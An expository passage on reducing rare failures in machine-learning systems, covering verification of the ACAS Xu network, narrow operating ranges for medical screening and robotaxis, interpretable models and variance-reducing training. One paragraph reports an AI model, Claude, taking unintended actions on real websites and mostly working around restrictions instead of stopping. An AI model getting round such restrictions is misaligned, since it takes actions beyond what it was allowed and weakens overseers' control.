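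When too many cases remain, the checker can cut the input region into smaller pieces and check each one separately. Cutting the range of each of five inputs into ten slices gives 100,000 pieces. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the same cuts would give 10³⁰⁷² pieces.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports that one such checker, Reluplex, proved that the ACAS Xu network never gives a wrong advisory in 125 regions of its input space. In another 52 regions, Reluplex ruled out particular wrong advisories.

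These proofs cover one decision at a time. Engineers might prove, for example, that the network orders a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Whether the two aircraft then miss each other also depends on how they fly and on the network's later decisions. Bak and Tran therefore checked whole encounters, working backwards from collisions:

1. They took every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.
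2. They divided positions, speeds and headings into a grid, and had the system round its readings to that grid, so that the network could receive only a finite number of inputs.
3. For each state, they worked out where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, and ran the network to see whether it would have given the command that led there.
4. They repeated this until no earlier state remained, which proves the rounded system safe, or until they reached a valid starting position, which reveals a path to a collision.

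Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found collisions that the original networks, without rounding, would also have caused. These collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed that sensors were perfect, that the system's own aircraft followed each advisory instantly and that the other aircraft only flew straight. When Bak and Tran narrowed the operating range by putting stricter limits on the speed of the system's own aircraft, they could prove the system safe, although only for the rounded version and under the same assumptions.

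Another method analyses the aircraft's motion and the network separately. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses it to prove results about vertical collision avoidance that hold for flights of any length. Two of its checks for level flight each took less than half an hour.

Larger networks remain difficult. Each year researchers compare their checkers in a competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural-network verification an open problem. The networks in the competition vary enormously in size:

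| Network | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | Image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 |

For an image classifier, a typical task is to prove that the label of one picture stays the same when its pixels change by less than a set amount. This is narrower than proving a network safe, so the bottom row does not mean that anyone can do that for a network of 138 million parameters. The checkers can also run out of time or give wrong answers. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Rounding is another source of error, because many checkers assume exact arithmetic and computers run networks with limited precision.

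The tools may improve quickly. The runner-up in 2026, from Bak and a colleague at Stony Brook University, was a checker they built in two months with an AI coding agent. But faster checkers won't remove a second obstacle. According to the National Academies, nobody knows how to state precisely, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A car that drives only on dry freeways in daylight has a narrow operating range, but its cameras still produce millions of pixels. For such systems, a narrower range mainly makes testing easier and doesn't make a proof feasible.

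### Screening for diabetic eye disease

A trial, rather than a proof, supports the narrow operating range of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first device that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images.

The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or older who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded pregnant women, because retinopathy can progress quickly in pregnancy, and people with persistent vision loss or earlier laser treatment of the retina. The clinic had to use one camera model, the Topcon NW400. If the photographs weren't good enough, the software gave no result, so the system combined a narrow operating range with a simple monitor.

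Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the software on 900 people at ten primary-care sites and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. Among the 852 participants whose eyes experts could assess, it returned a result for 819, or 96 percent. Of those 819, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621.

The software therefore missed about one case in eight, even within its narrow range. But the narrow range let the regulator judge from one moderate-sized trial whether that error rate was acceptable, because the trial used the same kind of patient, clinic and camera as later practice would. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, and patients with a negative result are supposed to return in a year, so later screening can still catch many missed cases in time. The figures do not apply to patients outside the range,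 who need an eye specialist.

### Widening the range in stages

A company can start with a small range and widen it as evidence accumulates. EU law takes this approach to approving driverless vehicles. The 2022 regulation covers only vehicles that operate in a predefined area, follow a fixed route or park themselves, and manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 of each type a year under a small-series scheme. In March 2026 the European Commission prepared to lift that cap, starting with self-parking cars, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path. The Commission can require this partly because a car moving slowly through a car park can nearly always stop.

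Robotaxi companies in California also began with tight limits. In June 2022 the state's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The cars could drive only on certain streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain, heavy fog or snow. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides at any hour across the city.

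Two months later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars. The flaw was in how the software responded after a collision, and limits on hours, speed and weather do not address that.

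Waymo kept expanding its service, adding freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. The next month it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such cases since the school year began, and had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus pickup and drop-off times. Waymo kept operating and changed its software instead. The district's restriction had a clear boundary, but it would have kept the cars idle for part of every school day, which gives a company that earns money from each ride a reason to prefer a software fix.

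### Restricting what a general-purpose model can reach

A company can limit what a general-purpose model can reach, even though nobody can list all the conditions in which people use it. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

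Cutting the connection prevents the model from harming websites whether or not it follows instructions, but it doesn't make the model less likely to misbehave. It also makes the evaluations less realistic, because many people let the model browse the web, so Anthropic may learn less about how Claude behaves in ordinary use.

### What happens to the excluded cases

The hypothetical model from the first section fails on about 110 of every million inputs. Suppose its owner excludes one condition, such as snow, that covers 3 percent of all inputs and 80 percent of the hard ones. The owner then turns away 30,000 of every million inputs, 8,000 of them hard and 22,000 ordinary.

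| Inputs | Number | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, still served | 968,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.7 |
| Hard, still served | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| All served | 970,000 | about 1 in 33,000 | about 30 |

That is about 31 failures per million inputs served, down from 110. But the 30,000 excluded cases still occur. When a robotaxi service stops for snow, some people stay home, and others drive themselves on roads the company considered too dangerous for its cars. If whatever handles the excluded cases fails once in 10,000, it adds 3 failures, for a total of about 33 per million inputs, served and excluded. If it fails once in 1,000, it adds 30, and the total is about 60.

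The company's figure is 31 per million in both cases. Burton's probability also omits failures on the excluded inputs, because it counts only inputs that satisfy the assumptions. The model would have failed on about 80 of the excluded inputs, so the restriction reduces total failures only if the alternative fails on fewer than about one in 370 of them.

### Failures that follow no named condition

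The example works only if most hard inputs share a condition that people can name. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, give reasons to doubt this. They call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people either don't notice or dismiss as irrelevant, and if the answer would seem wildly wrong to people. Attackers cause some of these errors by altering images, but ordinary photographs cause them too, and researchers have collected many such photographs in a set called ImageNet-A. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody can anticipate strange errors without a better theory of the patterns that produce them. If they are right, nobody can specify an operating range that excludes these errors without that theory either.

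Some failures occur under a condition that is easy to name but that nobody would have thought to exclude. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. They also warn that a system in an open environment, such as a public road, will encounter new kinds of objects even within its operating range.

The objection is weaker for some systems than for others. A proof that covers every input in a range also covers inputs nobody thought of, so Bak and Tran could find collisions without guessing where to look. Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that a medical system can make a wildly wrong mistake when it only decides whether a disease is present, but such a system can still miss the disease for reasons no doctor would anticipate. Many failures also occur in familiar conditions, such as rain, fog and darkness, which obscure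 a camera's view.

How much a restriction helps depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose the excluded condition still covers 80 percent of the hard inputs, but only half of the 100 or so on which the model would fail. About 60 failures then remain among the inputs served, twice as many as before. If the failures are unrelated to the condition, excluding 3 percent of inputs prevents 3 percent of failures, and the rate stays at 110 per million served. To find out which case is closest to the truth, a company has to record the conditions in which its model fails. At one failure in about 9,100 inputs, the company would need some 900,000 inputs to collect a hundred examples.

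## The case for replacing opaque models with interpretable ones

A company that looks for patterns in its model's failures has to wait for the model to fail. If people can read the model's decision rule, they may find a dangerous part of it before it harms anyone. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for preferring such models, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). It runs roughly as follows:

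1. An explanation that someone adds to an opaque model afterwards is not the rule the model uses.
2. On many problems, an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one.
3. When a decision can seriously harm someone, people should therefore use an interpretable model.

### Explanations added afterwards

Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the two agreed on every input, nobody would need the original, so they must disagree somewhere, and users don't know where. This is a serious weakness when failures are rare. In the worked example, hard inputs make up 1 percent of the total, so an explanation could match the model 99 percent of the time and still be wrong about every hard input.

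An explanation can also match a model's answers but give the wrong reasons for them. US courts use a risk score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this conclusion did not follow. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a simple model can use race to imitate a score that does not use it.

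Saliency maps, a common kind of explanation for image models, highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog that look almost the same, although one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network uses but not how it uses them. Mohseni and colleagues observe that designers mostly use such tools to improve their networks and seldom to support a safety assessment.

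### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's main example of an accurate interpretable model is a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida court data:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
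- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list produces false alarms and misses about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A judge reading the list can see that it ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know. COMPAS's extra factors also create more chances for data-entry mistakes. If clerks enter 1 percent of the factors wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

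The comparison with COMPAS is a weak test, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself says that people could probably read it if its owner published it. A better test came in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as the opaque ones on FICO's data.

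Interpretability can raise accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Accuracy improved more when people read the results and corrected errors they found in the records.

Rudin proposes that regulators forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under her weaker proposal, companies that introduce an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

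Equal accuracy is a poor test for rare failures, however. CORELS chooses the list that minimises:

share of examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. A rule that covers only half a percent of cases can't lower the error that much, even if it would save many lives. In the worked example, a rule that prevented all 100 failures on hard inputs would lower the error by only 0.01 percentage points, so the algorithm would leave it out unless λ was below 0.0001 or someone gave those failures extra weight.

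### Why simple models can be accurate

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many data sets allow many different models with nearly the same error rate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define a Rashomon set as all the models that come close to the best one on the training data:

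Rashomon set = {h in H : mean loss of h ≤ lowest mean loss in H + θ}

H is the collection of models under consideration, and θ is how much worse than the best a model may be.

The argument that such a set probably contains a simple model is geometric. Each model is a point, and the distance between two points measures how much the models' predictions differ. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, then every ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model, which is nearly as accurate as the best model. A larger set has room for more separate balls. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates this with a set that has room for four separate balls and so contains at least four simple models.

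The argument fails if the set of about equally good models is too small to contain a ball, or if simple models cannot closely approximate complex ones. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) expects this set to be large mainly when outcomes are noisy. For example, two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so no model can predict perfectly and many perform about equally well. In vision and language, the right answer is usually fixed, as it is when labeling a photograph of a chair, and Rudin acknowledges that very complex neural networks dominate in those fields.

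Measuring a Rashomon set directly is hard, so Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods on the same data, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they score about the same, the set is probably large and searching for a simple model is worthwhile. They also fitted increasingly complex models to 52 public data sets. On every data set, the best model's training error first fell and then levelled off, while good models became a smaller share of all the models available.

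Even a small tolerance θ can allow many more critical failures. The model in the worked example fails about 110 times in a million. If θ is a tenth of a percentage point, the Rashomon set can include a model that fails about 1,110 times in a million. Models in the set may also disagree about individual cases, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the simple ones are right about the dangerous cases.

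### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die shows what people can gain by reading a model. The aim was for hospitals to admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one data set they scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77 (guessing would score 0.5).

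The researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because the model would have rated asthma patients as low risk and hospitals would have sent them home without the care that had made their risk low. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that the same kind of model suits an insurer, which only needs to know how patients fare under existing treatment. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose the treatment.

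More testing on the same hospital records would not have exposed the problem. Asthma patients in the test data had received intensive care too, so the rule would have made the model look more accurate. A monitor that flagged unusual inputs would probably have missed these patients, because asthma is common.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed removing. For instance, because pregnant women also received prompt treatment, a network might have learned that they were at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

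Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets with a generalised additive model. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it has the form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each x is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and β₀ is a baseline. The computer learns a curve f for each fact, and people can plot and read each curve separately. A patient whose terms add up to −2.2 has about a 10 percent chance of dying. In the pneumonia model, a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 point, which raises that patient's chance to about 23 percent or more. The team also added ten terms that each depend on a pair of facts, such as age and cancer, and displayed these as coloured maps.

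The model had 56 terms and scored 0.858 on test patients, slightly better than the 0.846 scored by random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. It learned the asthma pattern again, but this time a doctor could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. In the model's curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The original project had not noticed either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that both had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

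This kind of inspection works best on small models. The same team built a model of hospital readmissions that was almost exactly as accurate as the best opaque method, but it had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could examine them all carefully, so the paper discusses only the six largest for each of three patients. Inspection also works best when a bad rule looks odd. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but they might have accepted an equally dangerous rule that sounded plausible.

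### Extracting a decision tree from a neural controller

Reading curves doesn't help much with a system that acts many times a second, such as a controller for a robot. A decision tree can replace some of these controllers. It asks a series of simple questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each path through the questions ends in an action. Trees are hard to train directly for control, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a neural network as a teacher:

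1. Train a neural network until it does the task well.
2. Let it run, and record each situation it meets and the action it takes.
3. Fit a tree to these records, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. Let the tree run, and record what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records, repeat, and keep the best tree.

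Step 4 is necessary because a tree's mistakes can lead it into situations that the network never meets.

The team extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes (questions and actions) for a simplified version of the video game Pong, where a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in tests. The team could prove that it never loses because each path through the tree covers a region with straight edges, and the ball and paddle follow simple linear rules within each region. The claim "the ball always comes back up" can therefore be written as a long formula of linear inequalities, and a program called a solver searches for a starting position that makes the claim false.

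The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not lose from that position, so extraction had introduced a failure that the tests missed. The team found the bad decision in the tree and corrected it by adding one node. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. The proof assumes that the simplified physics is exact, that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and that its vertical speed is at least a set minimum.

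On a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the tree did nearly as well as the network but had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can always trace the rules behind one of such a tree's actions, but can't work through the whole calculation themselves. Small neural networks are similar, because a computer can sometimes prove things about them even though people can't follow their rules.

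Smaller trees are easier to read, but they can perform much worse. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited trees to 1,024 final branches and compared them with the networks that taught them:

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
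| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The tree scored higher than its teacher network at landing, perhaps because the network had learned quirks of its training. On the two robots, the trees earned roughly half the networks' reward. For rare failures, the variation in results, shown after the ± signs, matters at least as much, and the trees varied more than the networks on all four tasks.

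These controllers also take in numbers such as positions and speeds, not raw images. In the original Atari version of Pong, the team had to extract seven such numbers from the screen for the tree. On a real robot, an opaque vision model might do that step, and a proof about the tree would not cover that model.

### AI-written code with machine-checked proofs

Extraction uses an opaque model to build a system that people can check, then leaves the opaque model out of the finished product. In a more ambitious version, a language model writes an ordinary program and a mathematical proof that the program meets a stated requirement, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the language model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

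Writing verified programs has become much more practical in a short time. Galois, a software verification company, found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent could finish many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage it. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf language models succeeded at writing verified programs 27 percent of the time in the language Lean, 44 percent in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 82 percent in Dafny. On pure verification tasks in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

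However, a proof covers only the stated requirement. If engineers require only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, so they must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Engineers can write complete requirements for sorting and for many rules about braking or keeping aircraft apart, but nobody can write them for deciding whether a mammogram shows cancer, just as nobody can define a car in terms of pixels. Verified code can therefore replace the part of a system that decides when to brake, but not the part that recognises a pedestrian.

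### Accuracy on tables, images and language

The second step of Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income and blood pressure. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 such data sets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

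Opaque models may be pulling ahead even on small tables of data. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained a neural network on millions of artificial tables. On average, it predicted better than earlier methods on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. This counts against Rudin's claim, from the same year, that complex neural networks cannot improve on simpler methods for noisy problems. But the result is an average, so a hospital would still need to compare the methods on its own data.

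Researchers have built partly interpretable networks for images. One that Rudin describes identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as its head with the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on. People can see which parts the network compared, but an opaque network still calculates how similar they are.

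Mirai, an opaque model, estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammograms. In *Radiology* in 2024, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues described AsymMirai, a simpler version that relies on differences between the left and right breast. A doctor can check where the two breasts differ, but AsymMirai was less accurate, scoring 0.79 for predicting cancer within a year compared with Mirai's 0.84.

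The disadvantage of using an interpretable model is much larger for language. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small language models trained so that nearly all the connections between neurons are zero. Because so few connections remained, the researchers could trace how a model does certain simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The parts responsible for a task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also explain only how the models did particular tasks, so even these models are not interpretable as a whole.

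### Whether readers notice mistakes

Interpretability can prevent a failure only if someone notices the problem and acts on it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the result. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but its estimates were practically the same in both versions.

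People who could see how the two-fact model worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow that output more closely. Participants who could see how a model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for an apartment with an odd combination of rooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

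These results weaken the case for showing a model's workings to a busy doctor or driver and expecting that person to catch errors one at a time. They apply less to the pneumonia project, where specialists studied the whole model before anyone used it, had time to investigate and could change what they found. The participants in the experiments were not property experts and saw one estimate at a time. But the pneumonia project is a single success, so it doesn't show how often specialists miss a dangerous rule.

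### Easier targets for attackers

Leech and colleagues warn that simple, deterministic systems are easier for attackers to understand and abuse, even though simplicity otherwise improves worst-case results. For example, if a bank publishes a rule that flags transfers above $10,000, a criminal can avoid it by sending $9,900 twice.

Rudin replies that a system people can cheat was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures the right things, people raise it by becoming more reliable borrowers. This answer works when the facts are hard to fake or when changing them achieves what the designers wanted. It also works when faking them brings no benefit, as with a patient who pretends to have asthma. The answer is weaker for fraud, because a criminal can change the measured facts and still commit fraud. Keeping a model opaque is only a partial defence, because an attacker who can submit many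 inputs can learn a lot from the outputs.

### A replacement in the worked example

The original model handles 990,000 ordinary inputs and 10,000 hard ones, and fails about 110 times. Suppose an interpretable replacement fails three times as often on ordinary inputs, or 3 times in 100,000. That gives 29.7 failures. If r is its failure rate on hard inputs, it fails less often overall only if:

29.7 + 10,000 × r < 109.9

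The replacement therefore has to fail on fewer than about 1 in 125 hard inputs. The original fails on 1 in 100.

| Replacement's failure rate on hard inputs | Failures on ordinary inputs | Failures on hard inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (no improvement) | 29.7 | 100 | about 130 |
| 1 in 125 | 29.7 | 80 | about 110 |
| 1 in 200 | 29.7 | 50 | about 80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29.7 | 10 | about 40 |

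A replacement can therefore be clearly worse on 99 percent of inputs and still be safer overall, if it is moderately better on the rest. If half of the failures on hard inputs came from one bad rule, like the one about asthma, finding and removing that rule would be enough of an improvement. But if the hard failures come from blurred images or faint tumours, inspecting the model may not lower r, and the simpler model may do worse on those inputs.

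The break-even point also depends on how many inputs are hard. If only 1,000 in a million were hard, the original model would fail about 20 times. The replacement would fail about 30 times on ordinary inputs alone, so it would be worse even if it never failed on hard ones. Attackers can also increase the number of hard inputs. A replacement that fails on 1 in 200 hard inputs normally fails about 80 times in a million. If attackers used its published rules to triple the number of hard inputs to 30,000, it would fail about 179 times. That is more often than the opaque model it replaced, as long as attackers could not do the same to that model.

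## The case for reducing performance variance

If no interpretable model is good enough for a task, engineers can still try to make an opaque one perform more consistently. A school that needs a bus driver might reasonably prefer someone who is competent every day to someone who is brilliant on most days and reckless on a few. Similarly, lower average performance can be worth accepting in an AI system if catastrophic failures become rarer. Leech and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers mostly compete on best-case results. Researchers seldom report, for instance, how much a method's performance changes with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

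### Distance from the threshold

The economist A. D. Roy worked out a rule for this kind of choice in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952). His investor cares most about avoiding disaster, which Roy defined as ending up with less than some fixed amount. For an AI system, the fixed amount becomes the minimum safe performance, t. Let μ be the system's mean performance and σ its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Roy's rule is to choose the system with the largest value of:

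k = (μ − t) / σ

This is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold. If performance follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, k also gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Φ(−k)

Here Φ(−k) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than k standard deviations below the mean. Suppose the threshold is 60 and an engineer can choose between two systems:

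| System | Mean | Standard deviation | k | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average | 90 | 8 | 3.75 | about 88 |
| Steadier | 85 | 5 | 5 | about 0.3 |

The steadier system scores five points lower on average but fails about 300 times less often. Its mean could drop to 78.75 before it failed as often as the other system, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out very quickly.

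The same calculation applies to the hypothetical model from the first section, which fails on 1 in 100 of its 10,000 hard inputs. If its performance on those inputs is normally distributed, the mean is 2.33 standard deviations above the threshold. Cutting the standard deviation by a quarter would raise that distance to 3.1 standard deviations and lower the failure rate to about 1 in 1,000. The hard inputs would cause about 10 failures instead of 100. The failure rate on ordinary inputs could then rise tenfold before total failures returned to 110.

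### What the bell curve takes for granted

The figure of 0.3 failures per million depends on the assumption that performance is normally distributed. A few thousand test results can show that the middle of the distribution is roughly normal, but they provide very little evidence about an event expected once in 3.5 million inputs. A mixture of ordinary and hard inputs may not follow a single normal distribution.

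Cantelli's inequality gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation:

P(performance ≤ μ − kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

For the steadier system, k is 5, so the inequality guarantees only that at most 1 input in 26, or about 38,000 per million, scores 60 or lower. The mean and standard deviation alone can't give a better guarantee, because a system that scores 86 on 25 of every 26 inputs and 60 on the other has a mean of exactly 85 and a standard deviation of exactly 5.

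Roy used a similar inequality, Chebyshev's, instead of the bell curve to show that the largest k gives the best guarantee. But the system with the better guarantee can still fail more often, as two more invented systems show. One scores 70 or 90 with equal chance, and the other scores 80 on 99 percent of inputs and 50 on the rest.

| System | Mean | Standard deviation | k | Failures per million |
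|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or 90 | 80 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 80, rarely 50 | 79.7 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 10,000 |

An engineer who followed Roy's rule would choose the second system, which fails on one input in a hundred, over the first, which never fails. The rule gives the wrong answer here because a score above the average adds as much variance as one equally far below it. Half of the first system's variance comes from scores of 90.

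### Measuring the tail itself

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, avoids this problem by averaging performance over only the worst share α of inputs, where the user chooses α. With α at 1 percent, the system that scores 70 or 90 gets 70, and the one that occasionally scores 50 gets 50. The measure also reflects how severe failures are. If the second system's rare score were 10 instead of 50, its failure probability would stay the same, but its conditional value at risk would drop to 10.

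If α is too large, the measure can rank the wrong system higher. With α at 5 percent, a fifth of the second system's worst results are 50s and the rest are 80s, so they average 74, which beats the 70 of the system that never fails. α should be close to the failure rate that the engineer cares about. The hypothetical model fails on about 110 inputs in a million, so its worst 1 percent would contain 10,000 results, nearly all of them safe. Setting α at 0.01 percent would leave about 100 results per million, but it is difficult to forecast such a small tail from test data.

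A computer can minimise this measure directly, as Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000). For a loss L, where higher is worse, they wrote it as:

CVaR = minimum over c of [c + (1/α) × E[max(L − c, 0)]]

The best c is the cutoff that separates the worst fraction α of losses from the rest. The second term adds the average amount by which those losses exceed the cutoff.

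### What each training method minimises

Researchers have several ways to make bad results rarer or less bad. None of the usual ones minimises variance as such.

| Method | What the training minimises |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Mean loss over all examples |
| Adversarial training | Mean, over all examples, of the worst loss that a small change to the example can cause |
| Distributionally robust training over groups | Mean loss in whichever group does worst |
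| Tail-weighted loss | Mean loss with extra weight on bad or important examples, or only the worst share α |
| Ensemble | Usually the ordinary mean loss for each of several models, whose answers are then averaged |

*Adversarial training* pits two calculations against each other, and *AdaGAT* (2025) accordingly describes it as min-max optimisation. Using the earlier notation, with δ for a change to the input, the goal is to find the model h that minimises:

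(1/m) × Σ max over allowed δ of L(h(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

For each training picture, the computer searches for the small change to the pixels that raises the loss most. It then trains the model to give the right answer for the changed picture, and repeats the search against the updated model. However, training still averages the loss over all the pictures, so a rare kind of picture still gets little weight.

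*Distributionally robust training over groups* deals with that weakness. The goal is to minimise:

max over groups g of (mean loss in g)

If the hypothetical model had one group of ordinary inputs and one of hard inputs, training would focus on the hard group as long as its loss was higher. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a related goal. For each possible condition, they subtract the loss of the best model for that condition from the loss of the model being trained, and they minimise the largest difference. This prevents a condition on which every model does badly from dominating the training.

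The method requires someone to name the groups first, a limitation it shares with narrowing the operating range. It also can't help a large network that fits its training data perfectly, because every group's training loss is then about zero. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that they first had to keep the network from fitting the data so closely. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in their tests, and average accuracy stayed high.

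A *tail-weighted loss* can be as simple as counting some examples more than once. In the worked example, giving each hard input 99 times the weight of an ordinary one would make the two kinds count equally in total. If nobody knows which examples are hard, the training program can pick out those with the highest loss at each step. But mislabelled examples also have high losses, so much of the training on a model's worst 1 percent may go toward fitting wrong labels.

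### The price in ordinary accuracy

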